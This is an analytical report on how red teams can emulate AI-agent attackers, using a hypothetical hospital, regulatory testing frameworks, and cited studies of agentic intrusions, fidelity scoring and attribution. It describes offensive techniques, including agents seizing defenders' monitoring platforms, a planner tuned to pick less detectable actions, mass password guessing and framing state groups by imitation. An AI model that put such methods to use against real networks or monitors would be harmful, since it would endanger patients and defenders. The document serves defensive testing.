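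Fabian favors anticipating attackers' methods. Fabian acknowledges that concrete intelligence on what attackers are building is limited, so the predictions are extrapolated from current trends. They include fake online personas that win a victim's trust over a long period, models that run on a compromised machine to avoid conspicuous network traffic, and cheaper attacks through software suppliers. Fabian also recommends that red teams simulate the "exact tools and techniques" that real attackers are developing, but with such limited intelligence, much of that simulation would be guesswork.

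Informed guesses can also be too cautious. Fabian expected open-weight models to match the leading models of August 2026 within six to twelve months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, free to download since November, already matches at least one of them, Claude Mythos 5.

The objection to anticipating future attacks is that testers can justify any scenario this way, since a prediction about next year can't be checked against incident reports. If they give the extortion group an unknown flaw in the hospital's portal, perfect stealth and unlimited money, the blue team will lose, and the hospital will learn only that it can't stop an attacker with every advantage. Commercial interests make this worse, because a supplier can predict the attack that its own product stops.

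A reasonable compromise is to start with an observed attacker, change as few entries as possible and record the evidence for each change. The hospital's extortion group is partly observed, because attackers have let agents choose steps inside real networks. The evidence for its use of an open-weight model comes from controlled tests. The figure of 200 simultaneous targets comes from VAPOR PANDA, and applying it to an extortion group is an inference. The limit of three runs is an assumption.

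These labels are most useful after the exercise. If the blue team misses the agent because nobody watches the alerts on Saturday, the finding applies to almost any attacker who works at weekends. But a miss that happens only because the testers assumed an unknown flaw is only as reliable a finding as that assumption. The labels also show which entries will go out of date. The hospital should review the entry on model access every few months, while the entry saying that extortion groups want money will stay accurate.

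### How financial regulators choose scenarios

Financial regulators have published a way to settle this dispute that other organisations can use, including the hospital, although banking rules don't apply to it. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025), an outside intelligence provider ranks a financial firm's likely attackers by intent and capability, explains why each one would want to attack the firm, and gives reasons for leaving others out. The provider then proposes a longlist of scenarios, generally at least six, and the firm's control team selects at least three.

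Together, the scenarios must include a loss of availability, a loss of confidentiality and a loss of integrity, meaning altered data. The hospital's plan would not meet this rule, because the extortion group makes records unavailable and both attackers read them, but neither changes them. A third profile might describe someone who alters the blood types in patients' records.

According to the ECB, scenarios should not rest on historical data alone, and the provider should consider what the chosen attacker will do next. This forecast should cover how sophisticated the attacker's techniques are, how quickly it adapts, how directly it heads for its goal and how well it knows the financial sector. An AI agent could affect at least the first two. The list does not include how decisions are divided between people and software, so the provider would have to add that on its own initiative. The guidance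 has the provider describe the attacker's methods with ATT&CK, which has an entry for obtaining AI tools but none for whether a person or software chooses the next step.

The guidance also lists the noise a scenario will create as a consideration, because it may affect the order in which testers carry out the attacks. At the hospital, the espionage exercise should come first. The security staff would be unusually alert after a noisy weekend extortion exercise, so a later espionage exercise would not show how well they detect a quiet intruder under normal conditions.

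Article 10 of the European Commission's regulation requires at least three scenarios in these tests, of which at most one may be "non-threat-led". That scenario may use a "forward-looking and potentially fictive threat" if it has high predictive value given how threats to the firm are likely to develop. The ECB calls it "scenario X" and expects the provider to tailor it to the firm. The testers can settle some of its details during the attack. Scenario X is optional, and a firm that runs only three scenarios must base at least two on intelligence about real threats.

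Article 10 does not mention AI, so a test can include an agentic attacker in either of two ways. The attacker can appear in scenario X, which was the natural place for it before such attacks were documented. It can also appear in a threat-led scenario, if the provider can name an attacker who has used agents and explain why that attacker would target the firm. After GTG-1002, whose targets included financial institutions, providers could make that case for many large banks. The threat-led route leaves scenario X free for something nobody has seen yet.

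### What regulators said about AI in 2026

European authorities issued several statements on AI in the summer of 2026, but none of them changed this rule. In a warning adopted on 25 June, the ESRB said that models can now develop exploits in minutes or hours, work that used to take experts days or weeks. It committed only to considering whether testing frameworks and future scenarios should reflect the new risks. The warning names no attackers, so an intelligence provider could cite it in support of a scenario X but could not build a threat-led scenario on it.

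On 7 July the chair of the ECB's supervisory board wrote to the chief executives of the large banks that the ECB supervises. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told them to submit action plans by 31 October. An annex suggests exercises on "high-speed, high-volume attack scenarios", widespread compromise through unknown flaws, ransomware and the failure of a cloud supplier. Buch offers these for consideration and does not prescribe any scenario for red teams. "High-speed, high-volume" describes the hospital's extortion group well but not its espionage service, so a bank that took its scenarios only from the letter would neglect patient attackers.

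The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets (the ESAs) went slightly further on 31 July. Their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) advises firms to develop their resilience tests towards "AI-enhanced threat scenarios", though it presents this as an illustration and states that it adds no requirement. The authorities also recommend more frequent checks, because attackers who learn from failed attempts and adjust quickly can exploit the gaps between annual ones.

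Britain has moved closer to changing the tests themselves. CBEST is its main framework for threat-led testing of important financial firms. It is one of the two non-EU frameworks most closely aligned with the European one, according to *Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks*, a study by Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA. CBEST requires attackers and scenarios that intelligence specialists consider plausible and severe. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, which most often imitated highly capable state attackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The Bank already listed "AI-driven automation" among the advanced techniques of highly capable attackers, alongside unknown flaws and custom malware.

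That association is now out of date, if Fabian is right that AI is giving less skilled attackers methods that only elite groups once had. A cheap agent with a small chance of success is plausible, but it may not look severe to specialists choosing scenarios for a single bank. It becomes severe when it attacks two hundred institutions and gets into four of them on the same night.

The Bank of England seems to have this in mind. According to UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade body, in July the Bank was considering AI scenarios for CBEST and for STAR-FS, a similar scheme open to more firms, with an emphasis on shorter response times and disruption at several firms at once. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November describes more sophisticated agents and open-weight models as making cyber risk a more prominent threat to financial stability. Business Quarter's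 *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank is now updating CBEST for attackers' changing capabilities and will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test of operational resilience.

The stress test may suit volume attackers better than CBEST does. A CBEST red team inside one bank can imitate how fast and persistently the agent attacks, and how little it does to avoid detection. It cannot show what happens when the same agent is attacking the bank's payment partners at the same time. The stress test can at least examine this, because it covers how the wider sector responds and restores its services.

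## Whether a red team needs an AI agent of its own

Once the hospital has a profile of the extortion group, the red team has to decide how to emulate it. In the profile, an AI agent chooses every step inside the network, with seconds between actions, from Friday evening onwards. The red team could use an agent of its own, which seems the natural choice. It could also talk the hospital's managers through the attack, run a fast script, or send in its usual testers with an AI assistant. Each of these three alternatives is cheaper, safer or easier to repeat than using an agent.

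### Five ways to play the attacker

In a discussion exercise, participants talk through an attack without using a computer. A facilitator tells the hospital's managers and the monitoring company that someone logged in with a doctor's password at 23:40 on Friday and reached the backup server eleven minutes later, then asks what each would do. The facilitator can add anything in the profile, including simultaneous attacks on other hospitals, which a test inside one network cannot show. The managers may discover that nobody on duty has the authority to disconnect the records system, but they will not learn whether the login would have set off an alert.

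A scripted replay carries out the attack on real machines, with the steps fixed in advance and timed to match the attacker's pace. The team can run it against several parts of the network at once, and again after a repair. It cannot find another route if one is closed, and it makes only the mistakes its writers included.

Human operators can use a model to plan, write code and interpret results while deciding on each action themselves. *From Promise to Peril* (2025), a position paper on language models in red and blue teams, lists planning attacks and simulating attackers' behaviour among the uses. By September 2026 red-team firms were pooling their work. Outflank's *Red Team AI Skills* (2026) announced that SpecterOps had released a public collection of AI "skills" for offensive security, with plugins for two established red-team platforms. Testers who work this way can emulate an attacker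 who directs an agent step by step well, but they are a poor match for the extortion group because they need sleep and correct the model's mistakes before the blue team can see them.

The other two options use an agent. In one, an expert lists the tasks in order and the agent works out how to do each one. In the other, the team gives the agent only a goal and lets it choose its own steps.

| Who plays the attacker | Speed | Scale | Adaptation | An agent's errors | Repeatability | Risk to live systems |
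|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator in a discussion | Described | Described | The facilitator improvises | Described | Fairly high | None |
| Script at machine speed | Yes | Yes | No | Only if written in | High | Low, as the team knows every action |
| People with AI help | Partly | Limited by staff | Yes | Few | Low | Moderate |
| Agent with an expert's plan | Yes | Yes | Within each task | Some | Moderate | Moderate |
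| Agent choosing its own steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low | High |

### Google's case for building an agent

In August 2026 Fabian, the head of Google's red teams, argued that blue teams' biggest blind spot is defending against attackers who use agents. Fabian said an agent can reach its goal before an analyst has looked at the alert, and concluded that red teams can best prepare an organisation by building their own agents.

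Under the proposal, a team starts by automating separate parts of its ordinary exercises, such as reconnaissance or lateral movement, and adds another part with each exercise. Later it connects these "subagents" through an orchestrator, a program that divides the work among them. Fabian expects that after a handful of operations the team will have a robust system that can simulate a whole attack. The proposal does not specify where people would approve the system's actions.

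The argument assumes, without saying so, that nothing simpler than an agent would expose the same weaknesses. Fabian's questions for defenders are a good way to test that assumption. The first is whether corrective controls have to wait for a person. The hospital can answer it in a discussion exercise, by asking the monitoring company what it may do at three in the morning without phoning anyone. Another is whether detection works close enough to real time, which the red team can measure with a script and a clock. Fabian also asks whether defenders can tell an attacker's agent from the legitimate agents that employees use. The assumption is much more plausible for this question, because a script written by a person may not behave like either kind of agent.

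### Speed without an agent

Much of the current evidence about AI-enabled attackers concerns speed. Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026) cites research in which breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another, had fallen below 30 minutes. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that attackers still have to get in, move around and take data out through channels that defenders can observe, and that "what has changed is the clock". If so, a red team can reasonably test defenders by running familiar attacks at the new speed.

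But AI can also speed up the preparation for an attack. Sophos describes a criminal whose agents produced nearly 80 software modules and more than 70 evasion techniques in days, work that would have taken weeks by hand. The same person later used the results to deploy ransomware. A red team would imitate this by adding newer and more varied tools to its script rather than running an old script faster.

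Scripts also take skilled people a long time to write, and AI can help with that. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a report on a real intrusion into a working exercise. A person first prepares the test network and writes a description of it, and the rest happens without human approval. A language model extracts the attacker's goals from the report, converts them into steps for that network and puts them in order. Caldera, MITRE's emulation platform, then runs the steps. When one fails, the system classifies the failure and prompts the model for a correction, in up to three rounds.

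The researchers tried four models on 11 reports from South Korea's internet security agency and ran each combination five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall. Its plans averaged 27 steps, of which 70 percent ran successfully at first and 84 percent after corrections. About 74 percent of the techniques in its plans also appeared in the corresponding report, but the plans covered only 52 percent of the techniques in the report. Writing and correcting a plan took a little over three minutes and cost 35 cents.

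These figures look better than they are. The model's instructions allowed it to insert a harmless stand-in where it could not produce a real action, so some of the successful steps may have done nothing an attacker would do. Choi and colleagues consider the test network adequately secured because it passed 91 percent of a government checklist, but the items it failed included firewalls, recent patches and antivirus software. They also compare their three minutes with MITRE's rate of one scenario every five months (14 in six years). That rate is how often MITRE published scenarios, which is a poor measure of how long one takes to write.

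On ten other reports, 33 percent of the system's steps succeeded before corrections and 65 percent after. The rate was 61 percent for AURORA, an earlier system that picks commands from a library of 5,555 known to work. A model's first draft of an attack is therefore much less reliable than a stock of tested actions.

Once a plan runs, a red team can save it as a repeatable script. The AI then helped write the exercise but is not part of the imitated attacker. The South Korean reports date from 2020 to 2024, before anyone had documented an agentic attacker, so the intruders in these exercises are not agentic, no matter how much AI the red team used to prepare them.

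### Adaptation without a language model

A script cannot change its attack path, however fast it runs. Yin, writing for the SANS Institute in March 2026, argues that traditional frameworks struggle to capture the "dynamic and adaptive behaviours" of advanced attackers. This is a good reason to want an attacker that adapts, but it does not show that the attacker has to be a language model.

Bounty Hunter, an add-on to Caldera by Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues, adapts its attack without an AI agent. In their main experiment, they gave it a range of network addresses and one final goal, which required control of a small Windows network. It broke into a workstation and searched stored scripts for an administrator's password. When it found none, it got the password another way and went on to reach the goal. The run took about 12.5 minutes on an ordinary laptop, with about 15 seconds for each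 choice. This pace is close to that of the real AI agent that Unit 42 timed.

The planner gives every action a value based on what the action makes possible:

f(a) = r + g × (the highest value among the actions that a makes possible),

where r is the action's own reward and g, set at 0.4, reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose the goal is to send a folder of patient records out of the hospital, with a reward of 1,000, and every other action has a reward of 1. Compressing the folder is then worth 401 (1 + 0.4 × 1,000), and finding it is worth about 161 (1 + 0.4 × 401). The value rises as the attacker gets closer to the records, and if one action fails, the planner takes the next best.

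A second formula makes the attacker quieter or noisier. The planner multiplies each action's value by dʷ, where d is a detectability score based on how much log data and how many alerts the action produced in a test, and w is adjustable. In one experiment, two methods of collecting the same information each had a value of 401, with detectability scores of 2 and 1.27. With w = −1, their values became 200.5 and 315.7, so the planner chose the quieter method. With w = 1, it chose the noisier one. A red team can set w to match the profile's entry on how much the attacker minds being noticed.

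When the researchers turned on random selection and repeated the exercise 1,000 times, they got 999 different sequences, averaging 15.6 actions. Raising the goal's reward tenfold cut the average to 5.2 actions and the number of different sequences to 628. The same planner can therefore emulate an intruder who wanders or one who goes straight for the records.

Like Caldera's own planner, Bounty Hunter depends on a written list of actions, and the researchers had to add 22 actions to it for the main experiment. Antivirus software recognises Caldera's standard components, so a team has to switch the antivirus off, make exceptions or supply its own components. If the antivirus is off, the exercise cannot show whether it would have stopped the attack.

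Language models let an emulated attacker use openings that nobody listed in advance. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) set agents running Claude Opus 4.6 against AI defenders on two cyber ranges. On the range that imitated a company network, the attackers took over the defenders' own monitoring platform in eight of ten experiments and used it to control other machines. None of the attacker profiles given to the agents included this tactic. A good human tester might have seen the same opening, but would probably have needed longer to exploit it.

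Fabian's premise still holds in a narrower form, that only an AI agent can improvise at machine speed for a whole weekend. Scripts can't improvise, people are too slow, and a planner like Bounty Hunter chooses quickly but only among known actions.

### Agents with and without an expert's plan

In *Autonomous Adversary*, a May 2026 study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues tested whether an agent improvises well enough to be useful. They built an isolated Windows network and had agents move through it from one compromised machine to a protected file, then remove their traces. The simpler of two scenarios had a single chain of nine tasks. The harder one had ten tasks, involved several moves between machines, and required the agent to recover a password and reuse it elsewhere.

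The agent had a planner, an executor that ran the planner's commands, and a judge that checked the results. The same language model did the planning and the judging. In one mode, an expert supplied the list of tasks. In another, the planner broke the objective into tasks itself. In the fully autonomous mode, the agent received only the objective and what it could see from the first machine, and had to map the network itself.

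The table gives the tasks completed out of those planned, in each model's best run.

| Model | Simpler: expert's plan | Simpler: own plan | Simpler: autonomous | Harder: expert's plan | Harder: own plan | Harder: autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
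| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 1/9 | 2/10 | – | – | – | – |

In the harder scenario, all four models completed a larger share of the tasks with the expert's plan, though none finished the chain. In the simpler scenario, the plan cut Sonnet's time from 199 minutes to 17.

The shares of completed tasks are hard to compare, because the agents set their own tasks in two of the three modes. Sonnet completed 16 of its 20 tasks in the simpler scenario, but its failures included getting into the final target. Opus completed 19 of 20 and reached the protected file. The one task it failed was obtaining the administrator's credentials, which the expert's plan treated as necessary, but it found another way in. A red team that scores its agent by completed tasks could easily rate a failed attack as nearly perfect.

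Reporting only the best runs probably understates the advantage of the expert's plan, because results varied more when agents made their own plans, and the best result tends to be further above the average when results vary more. Mamun and colleagues checked the judge model's verdicts by hand only in the runs with an expert's plan, so the other scores rely on the model's unchecked verdicts.

Most failures occurred when agents lost reliable control of the machine they were supposed to be working on, mishandled credentials, or mistook partial results for success. Agents that mishandled credentials often carried on as if they had an administrator's password when every attempt to find one had failed. One Sonnet run spent 29 minutes on a single search for credentials, found nothing, tried an old password on a new machine and got no further. DeepSeek did poorly partly because its hosting service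 repeatedly rejected requests.

These models date from 2025, and the best models have improved a great deal since then. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the much harder Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs, without an expert's plan. The Canadian results are therefore no longer evidence that agents cannot complete an attack alone, but they remain a useful warning about cheaper models and about Fabian's plan to build the parts first and join them later. Many of the failures occurred when one task depended on the result of another, so a subagent that works well in its own exercise may still pass a useless password to the next subagent.

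Mamun and colleagues recommend combining agents with close expert oversight, which suits a team that wants a dependable exercise. However, the expert who wrote the agent's plan knew the network and a route through it, which a real intruder would not. An agent with such a plan also makes fewer mistakes, such as repeated failed logins, and these mistakes are one of the blue team's best chances of noticing a real agent.

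### The agent's own habits

An agent's errors are realistic only if the attacker being emulated uses a similar agent. Balassone and colleagues used MITRE's descriptions to instruct their agents to act as five state-backed hacking groups. In every experiment, all five began by scanning the network and guessing passwords. Some of the groups are known for careful concealment, but none of the agents disguised its traffic or used the other usual evasion methods. Bounty Hunter's simple stealth setting did more to avoid detection than written instructions to imitate a stealthy group.

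Such habits may be an advantage when emulating the hospital's extortion group. The group runs an open-weight model on rented machines and does not much mind being noticed, so a red team that uses the same model will reproduce some of the group's habits without trying. An agent would be unsuitable for emulating the espionage service, where a person chooses every step.

A red team can also reproduce an agent's habits without the risk of running one on the real network. It can let an agent attack an isolated copy of the network, record the agent's actions, and replay them as a script. The blue team then faces the agent's real sequence of guesses, pauses and mistakes, which the red team can repeat exactly. Because the script doesn't react to the defenders, it is a better test of whether they notice the agent than of whether they can stop it.

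Without a recording, a red team needs many runs to compare defences. Suppose a live agent reaches the patient records in six of ten runs before the hospital changes its defences and in three of ten afterwards. If the change had no effect, a drop at least that large would still happen by chance about 18 percent of the time. With a script, one run before the change and one after can show whether it blocks a particular step.

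### Where people approve the agent's actions

Agents can also do damage. On Balassone's second range, which imitated a military network, some agents made more than 50,000 password guesses, and one crashed the console that ran the range. On the hospital's live network, the same behaviour could lock doctors out of patient records.

Having a person approve each risky step, as a precaution, makes the emulation less accurate. The extortion group's agent never waits for permission inside the network, so if the red team's supervisor takes ten minutes over each of six approvals, the monitoring company gets an extra hour that the real attacker would not have given it. The problem is smaller with GTG-1002, because that group's operators also paused to approve the riskier steps. The supervisor can approve the red team's actions at the same points and take about as long.

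When the red team emulates the extortion group, the supervisor can approve kinds of action before the exercise starts and step in only when the agent attempts something else. This preserves the tempo, provided that technical limits outside the agent contain it. Having the agent follow an expert's plan is a compromise, because the supervisor can review the whole list of tasks in advance, but not how the agent will carry out each one.

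The hospital should start with the discussion exercise, which is a less expensive way than using an agent to find problems such as nobody being authorized to disconnect the records system at night. A weekend replay can then show whether the monitoring company detects the attack and phones someone in time. If it doesn't, the hospital can fix that before using an agent. An agent that chooses its own steps becomes worth its cost and risk once the hospital can stop the scripted replay. It can then test whether staff can also stop an attacker who responds to being blocked by trying something else within seconds.

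## How to judge whether an emulation is faithful

Suppose the hospital's red team starts its agent on Friday evening, and by Sunday the agent has the access it would need to lock the patient records. The hospital now knows that this agent could get past its defenses. How much the result reveals about the extortion group depends on the emulation's fidelity, which is how closely it matches the group in the respects that matter to the test. If the hospital is testing whether its monitoring company phones anyone at night, matching the hours of the group's attacks matters a great deal, while matching its malware hardly matters.

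### Four kinds of fidelity

Red teams most often judge fidelity by checking whether they used the techniques that ATT&CK lists for the group they are emulating. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in Structured CTI* (2025) found that ATT&CK's public data lacks much of the detail testers need to run a multi-stage attack, so a team that uses every listed technique may still have to invent parts of the attack.

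An emulation is faithful in tempo if it matches the attacker's pace, working hours and pauses. The red team can easily check this by comparing the times in its own log with the attacker profile.

A faithful emulation makes the same decisions as the real attacker when something blocks it. A script that has started on a honeypot, a fake system set up to attract intruders, may carry on, while an agent can decide that the machine is not worth more effort, according to *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026). An agent working alone also reacts differently from one with a person behind it. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues gave 40 testers eight hours each on identical copies of a network. Half the testers had an AI coding agent, and the researchers also ran the same agent once by itself. On its own, the agent kept working on one web application,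 produced 22 valid findings and never reached the internal network. A tester whose agent had stalled on that application told it to try a different one, and got inside. A red team imitating a gang that leaves its agent alone should therefore not help the agent when it gets stuck.

The information a red team gives its testers can also change their decisions. *Rouxii* (2026) cites the Tularosa study, an experiment with 130 professional red-teamers, in which those who merely heard that there might be decoys made less progress and spent more effort.

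The last kind is fidelity of traces, the evidence that an attack leaves in logs and network traffic. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey of the recordings that researchers use to develop detection tools, considers realism the crucial limitation of emulated attack traffic. Two runs can use the same techniques and leave different traces. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes repeated runs of office tasks, such as scheduling meetings, in which an agent made the same sequence of tool calls but filled in different details each time. If the same holds for intrusions, one run at the hospital might set off an alert for a particular file name while the next, with an identical list of techniques, does not.

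An exercise can do well on one kind of fidelity and badly on another. If the hospital's testers used every technique in the extortion group's profile but worked office hours for two weeks, they would match the group's techniques but not its timing. The three security staff would be at their desks throughout the attack, whereas the real group would have finished before Monday. A script that used only half of the group's techniques but ran all weekend would be a better test of the night-time phone call.

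### Precision and recall

Two numbers borrowed from information retrieval describe how well techniques match. If O is the set of techniques that somebody observed in the exercise and P is the set in the target group's profile, then

precision = |O ∩ P| / |O| and recall = |O ∩ P| / |P|,

where |O ∩ P| is the number of techniques in both sets. Precision is the share of the exercise that was in character. Recall is the share of the group's known repertoire that the exercise covered.

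Suppose observers record 20 techniques, and 14 of them appear in a profile that lists 45. Precision is 70 percent (14/20) and recall is 31 percent (14/45). The low recall is not necessarily a fault, because a profile combines years of campaigns and no single intrusion uses every technique in it. Precision is easy to inflate, because a team that used only one technique, taken from the profile, would score 100 percent precision with 2 percent recall.

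Suppose that 12 of the same 20 techniques also appear in a different group's profile. The exercise then has a precision of 60 percent for a group that nobody was trying to imitate. If those 12 are all among the original 14, only two techniques match the intended group but not the other, so the 70 percent is weak evidence that the exercise resembles the intended group in particular. A red team should therefore score its exercise against several other groups as well. It would learn even more from a run in which the agent was given no group to imitate, because that run would show how much of the score the agent gets without trying to imitate anyone.

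The size of the profile also affects both numbers. In *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) analysed the 152 groups that ATT&CK listed in April 2024. A quarter had seven or fewer recorded techniques, while the North Korean Lazarus Group had 92. An exercise with 20 techniques cannot exceed 35 percent precision against a profile of seven. Many short profiles are probably incomplete. Saha and colleagues found that just 122 of the reports ATT&CK cites explicitly mention 470 techniques between them, more than the 451 that ATT&CK had linked to all its groups combined. A group may therefore use techniques that are missing from its profile.

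### Five imitated groups

*Synthetic APTs*, a June 2026 study by Balassone and colleagues, scored its agents this way. Claude Opus 4.6 imitated five advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are capable and usually state-backed hacking groups. Each imitated group attacked each of the two cyber ranges twice, once against each of two AI defenders, for a total of 20 runs. The attacker had about five and a half hours, and the defender had a 30-minute head start.

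One range represented a technology company with about 20 machines, default passwords on some equipment, and few barriers between parts of its network. The other represented a healthcare provider and a government agency in a military intelligence scenario, with about 15 machines and much stricter separation. Balassone and colleagues report that the attackers compromised the company network in all ten runs and the military one in none. The result was the same regardless of which group the attackers imitated or which model defended the network, and the researchers attribute the difference to the layout of the networks.

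The split is slightly less clear than it looks. They define a compromise as control of the system that manages the company's accounts, or of at least three machines. In one company run, the agent imitating APT44 took only two machines, but they counted that run as a compromise. An agent on the military range also took two machines, but only after the defender's session had ended, and they counted that run as defended. They counted the run that crashed the range's console as a draw.

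They then compared the techniques observed on the company network with each group's ATT&CK profile.

| Imitated group | Linked to | Matching techniques, of those observed | Precision | Machines taken (Opus 4.6 defending / smaller model defending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russian foreign intelligence | 33 of 41 | 80% | 3 / 6 |
| APT28 | Russian military intelligence | 32 of 45 | 71% | 6 / 12 |
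| APT41 | China | 27 of 42 | 64% | 4 / 11 |
| APT44 | Russian military intelligence | 25 of 42 | 60% | 2 / 10 |
| Lazarus Group | North Korea | 21 of 38 | 55% | 8 / 10 |

Each percentage pools the two runs for that group, so the spread from 55 to 80 percent shows differences between groups but does not show variation between runs. Recall, which the study calls adherence, was only 4 to 34 percent over all 20 runs. It would have been lower if the researchers had not first removed techniques that the cyber ranges could not support, such as attacks on phones.

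According to the study, the agents could be "plausibly mistaken for the real groups", even though their footprints "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles". Both can be true because most of the techniques the agents used were in those profiles (high precision), but they left out most of the techniques listed there (low recall). On the company network, the missing techniques included custom malware and the usual methods of concealment.

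The APT29 emulation shows that an agent can score well on technique and still behave unlike the group it imitates. It had the highest precision of the five, and the agent's instructions described a group that works over "months and years, not days". But the agent did its work in hours, and in one run it gave itself away by guessing passwords. A hospital that trusted the 80 percent would badly misjudge its chances of noticing the real group. The agents' decisions under resistance were no better on the military range, where most of them fell back on repetitive scanning and password guessing, whatever group they were imitating.

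The precision scores partly measure whether Claude followed instructions, because the researchers wrote each agent's instructions from the same ATT&CK pages that they later used to score it. Claude also drafted the lists of observed techniques from the logs, although a person checked them. No run used an agent without a group to imitate, so the scores have no baseline.

The study's appendix allows a rough check of whether a run imitating one group would also score well as an imitation of another. Of about 32 listed techniques that the agents used when imitating APT28, about 25 also appear in the appendix's list for APT41. Those runs would therefore have scored around 55 percent or more as imitations of APT41, and agents imitating Lazarus scored around 55 percent as Lazarus. Balassone and colleagues argue that the groups became distinguishable late in the attack, and they name one characteristic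 method each for APT28, APT29 and APT41. But they also report that each of those methods appeared in a run imitating another group.

### The dispute over attribution

The study gives two reasons why identifying attackers by their tactics, techniques and procedures no longer works, a change its subtitle calls "the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution". First, agents built on the same model behave alike whoever runs them, so techniques no longer distinguish one attacker from another. Second, anyone can frame a foreign intelligence service for an attack by telling an agent to imitate it, which could mislead governments that impose sanctions based on such evidence.

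These two parts are in tension. If every agent leaves much the same footprint, an attacker who tells one to imitate APT29 gets activity that looks like an AI agent's and frames no one. Balassone and colleagues answer that agents behave alike early in an attack and differ later, but the behaviors that differ later also appeared when agents were told to imitate other groups.

Single techniques were also probably a poor way to identify a group before attackers used AI agents. Saha and colleagues found that only 52 of the 152 groups, or 34 percent, had at least one technique that no other group used. Records showed 79 of the groups tricking someone into opening a malicious file. Two groups, TA459 and APT12, had five recorded techniques each and shared three, all of them very common.

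Combinations of techniques may be more distinctive. *To Change Or To Stick* (2024) examined which techniques tend to occur together in several groups' records and found very little overlap between the groups. Saha and colleagues similarly calculated that two groups share, on average, only 7 percent of all the techniques that either uses. They warn that incomplete records could produce the same result, because two groups with half-empty profiles will seem to have little in common. If combinations do identify groups, agents that all begin the same way could destroy some of that identifying information, and the study's warning would matter more.

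The evidence that agents behave alike comes mainly from one model in one scaffold. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge this and report that a preliminary check with a second scaffold reproduced the signatures of two of the five groups. Yu and colleagues provide some independent support. Of the 13 testers who reached the internal network with the help of an AI agent, 12 got in through the same application. Three testers without AI also got in, two of them through a gateway that nobody with AI breached. However, all the AI-assisted testers used the same model, so this is also evidence of consistency within one model.

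Different models seem to leave different traces. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr et al., 2026) used decoy services to try to identify attacking software from its behaviour. It picked the right model out of 15 about 90 percent of the time and, in a separate experiment, the right scaffold out of four 92 percent of the time. Agents told to hide their identity gave false names but still wrote in recognisable ways. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi et al., 2026) tried to link separate attack sessions to the same campaign. Its method ranked a pair of sessions from one campaign above a pair from different campaigns 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The method relies on records of prompts and tool use that a victim would not normally have.

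Knowing which model attacked the hospital does little to narrow the list of suspects if thousands of people use that model, but it could let investigators link the attack to others that used the same unusual combination of model and scaffold.

Investigators can also combine techniques with malware, threat reports and other data, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) describes. Malware can identify a group better than techniques can. In ATT&CK, 73 percent of groups had software that Saha and colleagues could link to no other group, but only 24 percent did in Malpedia, a larger library that includes many obscure groups. The agents in *Synthetic APTs* made no custom malware, so they did not forge one of the more distinctive kinds of evidence.

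Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplied the agent framework and the smaller defending model, and another works for the company that provided the ranges, but the paper declares no competing interests. These ties are a reason to be wary when the paper goes from reporting a precision of 55 to 80 percent to claiming that the agents could pass for state-backed groups, because the researchers never tested that claim on anyone. They could have given analysts unlabeled logs of the ten company runs and asked which of the five groups each run represented, a test in which guessing would get about two right. The ties are no reason to doubt the outcomes, which include ten unsuccessful attacks on the military range.

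The study shows that a list of techniques is poor evidence of who is behind an AI agent. A red team therefore should not tell a client that an exercise resembled APT29 just because 80 percent of the techniques used were on APT29's list.

### How many runs are enough

An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next with nothing changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this with 60,000 runs on 500 software-repair tasks. The share of tasks that an agent solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical rounds, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small early differences often led to different strategies. One agent solved 34 percent of tasks on an average attempt, 53 percent at least once in five attempts, and 16 percent all five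 times.

Intrusions are longer than software repairs and probably vary at least as much, so a single run is an anecdote. Even ten successes in ten runs prove less than one might expect. If the agent's true chance of success is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is p¹⁰. A standard 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end, so its lower bound is the value of p for which

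p¹⁰ = 0.025, or p = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69.

An agent that fails almost one time in three could succeed in all ten runs. A red team would need about 35 successes in a row to raise the lower bound on its success rate to 90 percent. Similarly, no successes in ten runs is compatible with a success rate of up to 31 percent.

The lower bound also depends on one doubtful result. If the company run in which the APT44 agent took only two machines does not count as a compromise, the record is nine out of ten and the bound drops from 69 to about 55 percent.

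The calculation also requires the runs to be independent and alike, so the red team should repeat the attack on a copy of the network and reset everything each time, including the agent's notes. The result will still apply only to that agent on that network.

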